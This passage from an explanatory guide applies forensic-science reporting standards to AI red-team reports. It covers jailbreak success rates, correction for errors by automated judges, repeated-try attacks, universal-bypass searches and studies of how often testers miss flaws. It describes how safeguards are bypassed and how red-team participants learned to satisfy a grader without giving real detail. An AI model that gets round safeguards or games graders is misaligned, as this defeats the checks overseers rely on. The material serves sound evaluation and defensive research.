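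Categorical opinions apply in the fewest cases. An expert may exclude a person as the source of a bloodstain, or classify a substance when no other plausible explanation fits the test results. The Regulator still treats these as opinions and requires the report to indicate their uncertainty.

### Four levels of issue

An expert must also decide how far a statement reaches. Suppose police find blood on a broken window and the DNA matches a suspect's. The guidance distinguishes four levels of issue, which in this case would be:

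- **Sub-source:** did the DNA come from the suspect?
- **Source:** did the blood come from the suspect?
- **Activity:** did the suspect break the window?
- **Offence:** did the suspect commit burglary?

The sub-source level applies only to DNA, because examiners cannot always tell which body fluid or tissue a profile came from.

An answer at one level does not settle the next. Even if the blood on the glass is the suspect's, he might have cut himself on it the following morning. For questions about an activity, ISO 21043-4 (2025), an international standard for interpreting forensic results, requires examiners to consider, where appropriate, the probabilities that the material would transfer, that it would stay in place, that the examiner would recover it, and that it would be there anyway for an unrelated reason.

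The Regulator encourages experts to answer questions about activities when they have enough information, because courts often need help at that level. Experts should not answer questions at the offence level. A doctor can describe a wound but not decide whether it meets the legal definition of "wounding". Even when a blood test effectively settles a drink-driving case, the court still decides the verdict. The Regulator advises experts who are asked to go beyond their science that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers".

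Experts can also mislead by reporting at too low a level. The *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), gives the example of a man accused of a sexual assault. An examiner finds a considerable quantity of the victim's DNA on his hands. Nobody disputes whose DNA it is, but the man says it came from ordinary social contact. If the examiner reports only that the DNA is almost certainly the victim's, the court may take this as very strong evidence of the assault.

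ENFSI says that a lack of data on how DNA transfers does not justify reporting only at the source level. An examiner who does so anyway must say explicitly that the rarity of the DNA profile does not address the alleged activity.

A red team could make the same mistake if a developer asked whether a novice could carry out a cyberattack with the system's help. The team might describe in detail how it bypassed the filter and never mention the novice. Even if every sentence were true, readers would probably assume the answer was yes. The Regulator suggests stating which level the findings address and, where helpful, which levels they do not.

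### How the European and international rules differ

ENFSI wrote its guideline for nearly sixty laboratories, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), and limited it to evaluative reports. The guideline defines technical, investigative and intelligence reports but sets no requirements for them. A red team following only this guideline would have no rules for reporting a simple count.

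In June 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published part 4 of its forensic standard, on interpretation, and part 5, on reporting (ISO 21043-5, 2025). National standards bodies across Europe, including the UK's, had to adopt both by the end of that year. European accreditation guidance now refers forensic laboratories to the two parts (*addendum to response to EA-4-23*, 2025). The Regulator describes the English guidance as broadly compatible with part 4, though more specific in places.

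The three sets of rules classify even a routine drug test differently. ENFSI treats the identification of cocaine as technical reporting, and the Regulator treats it as analytical interpretation. ISO does not count it as interpretation if the method is selective and sensitive enough to answer the question directly.

This proviso matters for AI because an automated judge's verdict can look like a laboratory result. The judge in the invented example makes mistakes, so its verdicts do not directly establish whether an attack succeeded, and the red team has to interpret them.

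ISO also gives investigative work a larger role than the Regulator does. Examiners may propose likely explanations, test them against new observations and rank them again. They may also estimate quantities, such as a car's speed. Whether the car broke the speed limit is an evaluative question under ISO, because it involves two competing propositions. A red team could likewise estimate how long an attacker would need to find a bypass, or evaluate whether finding one would take more than 100 hours.

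ISO is slightly stricter than the Regulator about guilt. It forbids examiners to address questions defined in terms of guilt or innocence, while the Regulator lets them address offence-level propositions as long as they do not try to answer the legal question.

ISO's part 5 and the Regulator also differ on limitations. Under part 5, a report should state the known limitations of its methods and opinions, but the laboratory may leave them out if it notes in the report that they are available and provides them on request. The Regulator expects experts to include limitations in their evidence. The Regulator's approach is the better model for a red team, since a reader who never asks for the limitations will not learn of them.

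The sharpest disagreement is over categorical opinions. ENFSI's guideline does not cover categorical identifications, such as "this gun fired the bullet". ISO allows a categorical opinion if the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any alternative proposition. The Regulator's glossary also refers to impossibility, but only under the alternatives the expert considered. The Regulator's main text requires only that no plausible alternative remain.

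In *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) argue that ISO has let unjustified certainty back into forensic reports. An examiner who attributes a bullet to one gun has compared it with that gun and perhaps a few others, and has dismissed all remaining guns without examining them. She has also decided how much doubt is tolerable, which is the court's job. ISO forbids examiners to present a categorical opinion as a fact, but Kotsoglou and Biedermann think this makes the standard contradictory, because an examiner who rules out every alternative is claiming the certainty of a fact.

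They consider a more favourable reading, in which the test is so strict that examiners will rarely pass it. They find this idealistic because examiners use their own judgment to decide what is impossible. They add that such judgments are vulnerable to bias, citing *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025).

The criticism applies more strongly to the claim that a safeguard has no universal bypass. An examiner at least knows what kind of object could have fired a bullet, whereas a red team cannot list every possible attack. Kotsoglou and Biedermann make an exception for cases in which the expert can check every alternative. A red team could check, for example, whether a simple filter blocks each of the 50 file types on a fixed list. It can also categorically reject the claim that a safeguard always works if it confirms a single failure.

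### A ladder for AI findings

Red teams can adapt the levels of issue. The ladder below is an analogy and does not come from the forensic guidance. Its upper levels concern what attackers could do in the future, whereas forensic levels concern a past event.

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed | Who can make the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The system gave this output. | The exact exchange, the system's version and settings, and a check of the content | The red team, with a subject expert if the content is technical |
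| Safeguard | An attacker can bypass the safeguard with these resources. | Results across a stated set of requests, and a record of the access, skill and time used | The red team |
| Attacker | An attacker could complete a harmful task. | A threat model, and tests of whether the output would help with the whole task | Experts in that kind of harm, working with the red team |
| Acceptability | The remaining risk is acceptable. | An estimate of the harm, and a decision about how much risk to tolerate for the benefits | The executive, board or regulator responsible for the decision |

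A claim at the output level mainly requires a good record. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that records, for each finding, the attacker's prompt, the system's response, how completely the system complied, and a link to the full conversation.

The platform then combines this compliance score with the category of the attacker's goal to rate the finding's severity, from "info" to "critical". These ratings can help engineers decide what to repair first. But neither the score nor the category shows whether an attacker could use the answer, so readers should not take "critical" as a claim about what an attacker could achieve.

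A public report often cannot include the exact exchange because it might help attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends weighing whether a disclosure documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit. The report may still give the system's version, broad attack categories, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitised examples. The red team can reserve the full exchange for readers who have permission to check it.

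To make a claim about the safeguard rather than a single output, the team must show that its method works on more than one request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test in which people tried to find one method that would get answers to eight prohibited questions. A language model graded the answers, and an answer succeeded if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

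A reader needs all these details to understand what "bypassed" means, and also needs to know what resources the participants had. In this test, they had programmatic access to the protected model and self-reported how long they spent developing each attack. Self-reported times should be labeled as such, since people may misremember them or leave out failed attempts.

Even a high-risk vulnerability in this sense does not establish what an attacker could do, because an answer could earn half the marks and still omit the one step that makes a procedure work. A claim about what an attacker could do needs a threat model, which states who attacks, for what goal, and with what access, skill and resources. Experts in the relevant harm must then test whether the answers are correct and whether they help with the parts of the task that the AI system does not perform. For a biological weapon, that requires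 biologists, because expertise in bypassing filters is not enough.

*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), which is about red teams that challenge company strategy, offers labels that could mark how well each step is supported. It calls a claim "documented" if current, traceable evidence supports it, "inferred" if it rests on similar cases or expert judgment without a direct test, and "asserted" if it lacks sufficient evidence. For example, an AI red team might have documented a bypass but only inferred that a novice could use the output.

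Whether the risk is acceptable depends partly on value judgments, such as how much danger to the public a company may accept in return for a useful product. Technical skill does not qualify the red team to make these judgments. A developer might promise not to release a system if testers find a universal bypass within 100 hours. Finding one would then practically settle whether to release the system, but the responsible executive would still make the decision.

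To keep that decision from altering the findings, *From Battlefield to Boardroom* also proposes that the red team report directly to a committee of the board and that management respond separately. Managers could correct factual errors but not delete, soften or rewrite findings.

The team should choose the level and the propositions before it starts its attacks. ISO requires examiners to specify propositions before the analysis and to justify and record any later change. ENFSI illustrates the danger of a later change with a man accused of kicking in a double-glazed window. The examiner expects many fragments from both panes on his clothes but finds only two, which match one pane. Changing the question to whether those two fragments came from that pane would be misleading, because it would hide how little glass was found.

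If a red team sets out to find a universal bypass, obtains one prohibited answer, and reports only whether that answer was harmful, readers will not learn that the search for a universal bypass failed.

### Classifying the invented results

In result (a), the automated judge's flagging of 12 of 400 attempts is a fact. How many attempts succeeded is an analytical question at the output level. The judge's errors could change the answer considerably, since a judge that wrongly flags 2% of failed attempts would flag about eight of 400 even if every attack had failed.

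Result (b) is factual and also belongs at the output level. The expert confirmed none of the flagged outputs from 3,000 attempts as a success. Saying "none of the 3,000 attempts succeeded" would go further, because the expert did not review the unflagged outputs. This is the Regulator's distinction between finding none and none being present.

For result (c), it is a fact that experts searched the safeguard for 200 hours and found no universal bypass. But readers want to know whether one exists, so the report also needs an evaluative statement that compares the proposition that the safeguard has a universal bypass with the proposition that it has none.

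| Result | Claims too much | Claims too little | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "Attackers will get past the safeguards 3% of the time." | "The judge makes mistakes, so its 12 flags tell us nothing." | "The automated judge flagged 12 of 400 attempts, one per goal, but its known errors mean that the true number of successes may differ." |
| (b) | "The system cannot produce material in the most severe category." | "We confirmed no successes, so we have no findings in this category." | "We made 3,000 attempts in the most severe category, and an expert who reviewed every flagged output confirmed no successes." |
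| (c) | "The safeguard has no universal bypass." | "The search found nothing, so it tells us nothing about whether a bypass exists." | "Our experts found no universal bypass in 200 hours, which is more probable if none exists than if one does." |

The overstatement in (a) turns a count of flags into a prediction about attackers, who may use other methods and try more than once. The understatement in (b) is wrong because a null result is also a finding under ENFSI's definition. The report should say that none of the three results shows whether an attacker could complete a harmful task or whether the risk is acceptable.

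The sentence that fits (c) does not yet include how much more probable a failed search is if no bypass exists than if one does. To estimate this, the team needs to know how often it would find a bypass that existed. Result (d), in which the team found seven of ten planted flaws, is evidence about its ability to find them, so the report should not list this result among the findings about the system.

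## Reporting an attack success rate

In result (a) of the invented engagement, 12 of 400 attempts were flagged, which looks like an attack success rate of 3%. A reader may want to compare that with last year's rate, a competitor's or a regulator's limit. Chouldechova and colleagues asked when such comparisons are sound. They re-examined widely cited jailbreak studies and concluded that the reported rates often did not support the studies' claims.

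### What a rate estimates

If 65% of the patients on a new drug in a medical trial survive for three years, doctors use that share to estimate survival among similar patients outside the trial. Similarly, a red team tests a sample of attack goals to estimate how likely a certain kind of attack is to succeed on a certain kind of goal. Nobody can tell what the resulting success rate estimates until the team has defined both the kind of attack and the kind of goal.

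Chouldechova and colleagues propose defining them in a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- **Success criterion:** which responses count as a success for the attacker. An ideal expert would apply this criterion without error, while the team's actual judge only approximates it.
- **Distribution of goals:** which harmful requests the test represents, and how common each kind is among them.
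- **Conditions:** what the attacker knows, may do and can spend, including the number of tries.

They argue that comparing two attack success rates is sound if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement. For example, three-year survival on one drug is not comparable with two-year survival on another, however many patients are enrolled. Even when two teams define success identically, their rates may be misleading because one team's judge often mistakes failures for successes, which makes that team's measurement invalid.

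### One try or 392

One study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack method and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that its method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the description of the experiment that the new method had 392 tries at each goal and was counted as successful if any of them worked, while the established method had only one try.

If an attacker makes k independent tries, each with probability p of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.01 and k = 392, the chance that every try fails is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, which gives the 98% chance of success mentioned earlier. Readers cannot tell from the published figures which method is better, because nobody gave both methods the same number of tries.

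Sending the same prompt many times can rival elaborate attacks. Another study had compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing roughly 50 tries per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of its 160 prompts, unaltered, 50 times to one of the models that had seemed safest. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. A study that allows many tries should show that its method beats repeating the unaltered prompt the same number of times.

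The number of responses allowed per goal can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on a small open-weight model. Attack A succeeded on 32% of goals with one response per goal, and attack B on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed at most five, A succeeded on 66% and B on 16%. The researchers had also changed how B searched and ran each version only once, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

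### Ways of counting

Definitions of the attack success rate vary. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines it as a share of all the inputs sent to the system. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published rates usually give the share of goals achieved. Suppose a team makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The share of attempts that succeed is 5%. The share of goals achieved is 50% if each success is on a different goal, but 5% if all the successes are on the same five goals.

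A team that counts goals must also say how many attempts have to succeed for a goal to count. Most studies require only one. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this with a stricter rule that requires every attempt to succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. The table applies several rules to ten attempts per goal against an invented system, where half of all attempts succeed whatever the goal.

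| What the team counts | Expected rate |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, as a share of all attempts | 50% |
| Goals achieved on the first attempt | 50% |
| Goals achieved on at least one of ten attempts | 99.9% |
| Goals achieved on all ten attempts | 0.1% |

All of these figures are correct. The 99.9% matters to an attacker who needs one good answer and can recognise it, while the 0.1% matters more to someone who wants to build a dependable criminal service on the system.

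The team must also say whether it allowed a different attack for each goal. If five attacks each succeed on a different 20 of 100 goals, together they achieve every goal, but no single attack achieves more than 20%. A report that gives only the 100% figure could lead readers to think the team had found one attack that works on every goal. If the team tries many attacks and picks the one that scores highest, it should test that attack again on new goals, because its lead over the others may be partly luck.

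In result (a) the team made one attempt per goal, so the share of attempts and the share of goals are both 3%.

### Goals that break no policy

Many of the 160 prompts in the study of 17 methods were harmless, such as the request for dating-app tips mentioned earlier. Without any attack, the prompts succeeded on the first try 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. Rates this high were a warning that either the models were extremely unsafe or the prompts did not measure safety.

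Chouldechova and colleagues found that many prompts in the political activities category were questions about whether the model could do something, such as help build a system for political lobbying, so a model could say yes without doing it. In the study's sample outputs, Llama 3 asked for more details when given a request for campaign policy proposals. It refused the one prompt in the category that would clearly have led to a violation of OpenAI's policy.

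Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related weakness. A team might write more effective attack prompts for adult content than for hate speech, and then conclude that the system is weaker on adult content. The comparison would be fair if each set of prompts represented what users send, because the difference would then reflect how the system behaves in use.

A red team can screen for harmless goals by writing down which rule a compliant answer to each goal would break. It can also send every goal to the system without an attack and look closely at any the system complies with.

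### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's flags come from two sources. Let a be the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Caught successes contribute TPR × a to the reported rate. Failures make up 1 − a of the attempts, so false alarms contribute FPR × (1 − a). Therefore:

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

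Solving for the true rate gives:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this correction to a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The judge in result (a) catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, so the corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%.

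Chance also affects the count. The 95% interval for 12 out of 400 runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, which is roughly the range of underlying rates that could easily have produced 12 flags. The same correction, applied to both ends, makes the lower end negative, and the team should report that as 0. The corrected result is 1.1%, with an interval from 0 to 3.6%.

This interval treats the judge's error rates as exact, but the team could only estimate them from a sample. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of failures instead of 2%, it would produce 12 flags on average from 400 failed attacks, and the corrected rate would be zero. If it wrongly flagged 1%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the team had measured the judge's errors on 100 known successes and 100 known failures, the interval would widen to between 0 and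 about 4.7%.

Uncorrected rates are most misleading for systems that resist most attacks, because nearly all the attempts are failures that the judge could wrongly flag as successes. Lee and colleagues derive the true success rate at which false alarms and missed successes cancel out, which is about 17% for the judge in result (a). The reported rate will tend to be too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above.

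Checking the flagged outputs by hand is easier than correcting the rate with algebra. At a true rate of 1.1%, about four of the 12 flags would be real and eight would be false alarms. An expert could read all 12 outputs in an afternoon and replace the estimate of false alarms with a count. The expert should also read a random sample of unflagged outputs, since the judge misses some successes.

Where a full review is impossible, the report should give both the raw and the corrected rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, does this. Its main results are a lower bound, which counts only violations that a program could verify, and an unadjusted estimate, which adds the cases the judge flagged. It gives the corrected rate separately as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the answer depends on assumptions. Reporting it separately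 is sensible when the judge's error rates are only rough estimates. For result (a), however, a headline rate of 3% would be nearly three times the best estimate, so the report should give the corrected rate right beside it.

### How far to trust a judge's error rates

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, one family of attacks had a success rate of 96.0% when a program judged the responses by looking for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only restated the request. The program had counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

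Better judges exist, but their accuracy depends heavily on what they are judging. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. Even that judge would make too many errors to measure a true success rate of 1% without correction.

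The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful behaviour, agreed with human labels on 88% of responses in one of Mu's sets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the same classifier on responses to plain harmful requests and found it was right only 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Average accuracy across several judges and attacks was barely better than chance.

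Part of this gap probably comes from how the responses were chosen. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Its results suggest that a judge can do well on a standard test and badly on the doubtful cases that determine a low success rate. Because of how the responses were selected, the results do not mean that judges misclassify half of all responses. Agreement among judges is not a safe substitute for human labels, because for some kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong.

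If a judge makes different errors on different systems, two equally safe systems can appear to differ in safety. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. On one system, the judge catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the reported attack success rate is 60%. On the other, it catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%.

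In one published case, changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. A red team should therefore measure its judge's errors on outputs from the system it is testing and the attacks it is using.

### What 100 tries per goal would do

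The corrected rate of 1.1% describes a single try, and an attacker can usually try again. Suppose every goal has the same chance of success on each try, 1.14% before rounding. After 100 independent tries at each goal, an attacker would succeed on 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^100 of the goals, or about 68%.

If four or five of the 400 goals succeed every time and the others never do, the success rate is again about 1.1% with one try per goal, and it stays the same with 100. If nine goals succeed on half of their tries and the rest never do, the rate rises from about 1.1% with one try per goal to just over 2% with 100.

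Result (a) cannot distinguish these cases because the team tried each goal only once. For a given average, repetition produces the highest success rate when weakness is equal across goals, so 68% is a ceiling for an attacker who merely repeats the team's attempts. That ceiling is uncertain, and would be 97% if the true average were 3.6%, the upper end of the interval.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect when they repeated part of the experiment behind the 0.89. As they made the model's responses more random, the success rate on a single try stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. But the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose, because more goals went from almost no chance of success on each try to a small one, and the chance of at least one success then grows quickly over repeated tries.

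To find out how widely the weakness is spread, a team has to try the same goals several times. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 tries per goal to predict the success rate after 1,000. They fitted a curve, called a beta distribution, to the success chances of all the goals together. Estimating each goal's chance separately would give zero for a goal whose 100 tries all failed, when its true chance might be 1 in 500.

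Under this model, the share of goals not achieved after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where the fitted number α describes how many goals have a close-to-zero chance of success on each try. If half the goals have not been achieved after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 20% will remain after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, AI model and judge, the predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the simple method. In the experiments, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one try but a higher rate by 15 tries.

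Such forecasts cannot show that some goals are out of reach, because a beta distribution gives every goal a nonzero chance of success and the predicted rate therefore always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues also compared their predictions with the verdicts of automated judges, whose false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes would report success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts per goal, even if every attempt failed. The judge in result (a) wrongly marks 2%, so after 100 attempts per goal it would report success on about 87% of goals, again even if every attempt failed. Both calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent. If the errors are concentrated on a few goals, the false success rate will be lower.

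The team can limit the effect of false alarms by having a person check the flagged responses for each goal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. In one of its comparisons, an attack that relied on a very large number of tries had the highest reported success rate but the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

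### Judged successes that are of little use

A response may break the rules and still give an attacker little help. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts responses into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. Many judges combine several of these categories. In one dataset that Mu used, none of the 330 responses were outright refusals, but human labelers counted only 73 as successful jailbreaks.

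It's hard to measure how useful a dangerous answer is, because few people can check instructions for a weapon and nobody should try them out. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, using eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and checking the answers against known solutions. They define the "jailbreak tax" as the share of its original accuracy that a jailbroken model loses, counting only the questions it answers.

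The tax reached 92% for some attacks and was close to zero for others. In one test, a model originally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, but only about 8% of those it answered under attack. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack got an answer and how good the answers were. Readers may therefore learn little from a ranking by success rate about which attacks would help a criminal most.

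The tests used models from 2024, and solving school mathematics only loosely resembles planning an attack. Newer models may lose less accuracy when jailbroken. For a report, the variation in the tax between attacks matters more than its size. Some attacks barely reduce accuracy, so a red team can't assume that jailbroken answers are poor and discount its success rate accordingly.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which came out before *Constitutional Classifiers++*, provides further evidence from a real red-teaming exercise. When researchers read responses that an automated grader had scored highly, they found that many included key words from the grading criteria but lacked the detail someone would need to act on them, so the participants had, in effect, learned to satisfy the grader.

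How useful an answer must be to count as a success depends on the harm. An error in one step of a set of instructions may make the whole answer worthless, but as Nguyen and colleagues point out, harassing text may do damage even if it is inaccurate. The report should therefore state a success criterion for each kind of harm. If the judge only checked whether the model complied, the report should state that too, so that readers don't assume "success" means real help to an attacker.

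### Whether to report a rate at all

Because a rate can mislead in so many ways, a red team might do better to report none. Chouldechova and colleagues make the weaker claim that many exercises neither can nor should produce measurements. They cite Anthropic's description of red teaming as a qualitative method that can lead to automated, quantitative tests.

This view is persuasive for searches in which experts adapt to what they see. Suppose a team types 3,000 prompts over several weeks and the last one is a universal bypass. Anyone who learns the bypass can now get past the safeguard almost every time, yet dividing one by 3,000 gives a success rate of 0.03%, which suggests a very strong safeguard. The 2,999 failures reflect how the team searched. They are little help in predicting how future attackers will do, because those attackers may start from the published bypass. For the same reason,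 the 200-hour search in result (c) should not be reported as a rate. Hours of effort are a more natural unit.

But if a report leaves out every number, a reader who sees one alarming output can't tell whether it appears on every second try or once in 10,000. That difference affects how much effort an attacker needs and how soon the developer should act. The team can provide a meaningful rate by separating the search for attacks from the measurement. Once it has found an attack that works, it can keep its wording fixed, choose a new list of goals and a number of tries in advance, and report how often the attack succeeds. The report should present the result as the rate for that attack, not for the whole exercise.

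Result (a) can support a rate if the team chose its 400 goals before it began and did not replace any that looked unpromising. Result (b) has no confirmed successes, so the team should report an upper limit on the rate instead. Neither figure covers flaws that the team's methods would have missed.

### What must accompany a rate

Chouldechova et al. and Nguyen et al. both recommend what researchers should record and report. The table adapts their advice to red-team reports and shows which of the recommended details the description of result (a) already includes.

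| Item | What to state | Result (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Whether success means a response without a refusal, a policy violation, useful help or a completed task | Missing |
| Unit | Whether the rate counts goals or attempts, how many tries each goal had, and how many had to succeed | One attempt at each of 400 goals |
| Goals | How the team chose them, what they represent, and which rule a compliant answer would break | Missing |
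| System | The version, the settings and the safeguards in place | Missing |
| Attack | The attacker's access and budget, the rule for stopping, and the team's instructions, which can change the rate on their own | Only the number of attempts |
| Baseline | The rate for the same requests without an attack, with the same number of tries | Missing |
| Judge | Its version and threshold, its error rates on outputs like these, the size of the sample behind those rates, and whether it also guided the attacks | Catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures; sample size missing |
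| Uncertainty | The raw and corrected rates, with intervals, and what the intervals leave out | 3.0% raw (1.7% to 5.2%); 1.1% corrected (0 to 3.6%), taking the judge's error rates as exact |
| Usefulness | Who checked whether the successful outputs were correct and detailed enough to use | Missing |

A public report may have to withhold the goals and the attacks, but it can still describe how the team chose them. The team should settle these items before testing and save every prompt, response and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues tried to reanalyse existing data but had to run new experiments because the saved records were not detailed enough.

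## Measuring how often a red team misses flaws

A success rate covers only the attacks that a team tried. To judge what the team may have missed, readers also need evidence about the testers, especially how often they find a flaw when one exists. Without it, readers will guess, and in forensic science they greatly overestimate experts' accuracy. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) cites an online experiment in which mock jurors put the chance that a fingerprint expert wrongly links two people's prints at about 1 in 5.5 million. The FBI's own studies suggest a rate of about 1 in several hundred.

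### Why PCAST asked for black-box studies

PCAST calls a method subjective if it depends on significant human judgment, such as deciding how similar two prints must be. Because nobody can inspect an examiner's reasoning, PCAST held that only "black-box" studies can show how reliable such a method is, and that training, experience and certification are no substitute. In a black-box study, many examiners judge many cases whose true answers the organisers know, and the organisers count the errors.

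Ordinary casework can't supply the error rate either, as Malone's count of his own hair comparisons showed. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit made a similar mistake when he testified that the error rate was one per 11 million cases. He based that figure on the single error the agency knew of in 11 million identifications.

Expert red teaming is subjective in PCAST's sense, since the expert decides what to try next and when to give up. Failures that surface later reveal only some of what the testers missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

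PCAST set conditions for a sound study. The cases should be as difficult as real ones, and neither the examiners nor the people they deal with should know the answers. The organisers should fix the design in advance, have no stake in the outcome and let other scientists check the data. Separate groups should then repeat the study.

### What the fingerprint studies found

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) was the first large study of this kind. Each of 169 examiners received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different people in the other 224. The researchers searched a database of more than 58 million people for close look-alikes to make those 224 pairs difficult.

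The examiners wrongly linked prints from different people in 6 of 4,083 comparisons, or 0.1%. They wrongly excluded a true match in 7.5% of comparisons. About 85% of the examiners made at least one wrong exclusion during the test, although 65% said they didn't know of any they had made since their training.

Overlooking a real flaw is more like a wrong exclusion than a wrong identification, so the 0.1% rate of wrong identifications is not a good estimate of how often red teams miss flaws. The survey answers also suggest that testers are poor judges of how much they miss.

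PCAST accepted only one other fingerprint study as properly designed. Examiners in that study, run by the Miami-Dade police, made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 4.2%. PCAST calculated that the true rate could reasonably be as high as 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 306 for the FBI study. The Miami-Dade test should have been easier, because its organisers had not searched a large database for look-alikes. They thought 35 of the 42 errors were probably clerical, and leaving those out would lower the rate to 0.7%. PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results. A red team should likewise count a planted flaw as missed even if it is sure it would have found the flaw with another day's work.

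A newer study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), tested 156 examiners. Each received 20 pairs of prints from the same finger and 80 from different people. To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the organisers did not tell the examiners this proportion.

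| True answer | "Same source" | "Different source" | Inconclusive | Print unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 62.6% | 4.2% (wrong) | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Different people | 0.2% (wrong) | 69.8% | 12.9% | 17.2% |

One participant made most of the false identifications. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) also found that a small number of its 173 examiners made most of the errors. An average for a whole profession may therefore describe a particular tester badly, so a red team should report its own results instead of those of red teams in general.

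Writers can also misstate a correct rate by reversing it. A summary by the National Institute of Justice describes the 0.1% in the FBI study as one mistake in every 1,000 times that examiners declared a match. The 0.1% is actually the share of pairs from different people that examiners wrongly declared a match. Of all declared matches, 99.8% were right, so about two in 1,000 were wrong, and that figure would change if the organisers included more or fewer true matches. For the same reason, a team that finds 70% of planted flaws will not necessarily be right 70% of the time when it reports that a system has none.

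### How to count an inconclusive answer

In the 2025 study, examiners gave no definite answer for about a third of the pairs. Researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive answers in an error rate. PCAST excludes them and, to show why, gives the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Dividing the false matches by all the tests gives an error rate of 1%, even though all 10 definite answers were wrong.

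Leaving out inconclusive answers often changes the error rate less than that. In a handwriting study that Kukucka (2022) criticises in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, it raises the false positive rate only from 3.1% to 3.6%. But it can hide how rarely a method reaches the right answer. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier firearms study with a false positive rate of 1%. Examiners in that study recognised only 65% of the cartridge cases from different guns as different, and called 34% inconclusive. Leaving out the inconclusive answers implies that the examiners were right about 99% of these cases.

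Other researchers would count an inconclusive answer as an error whenever the evidence was good enough for a definite one. Somebody would then have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, and a panel of experts might be wrong about that.

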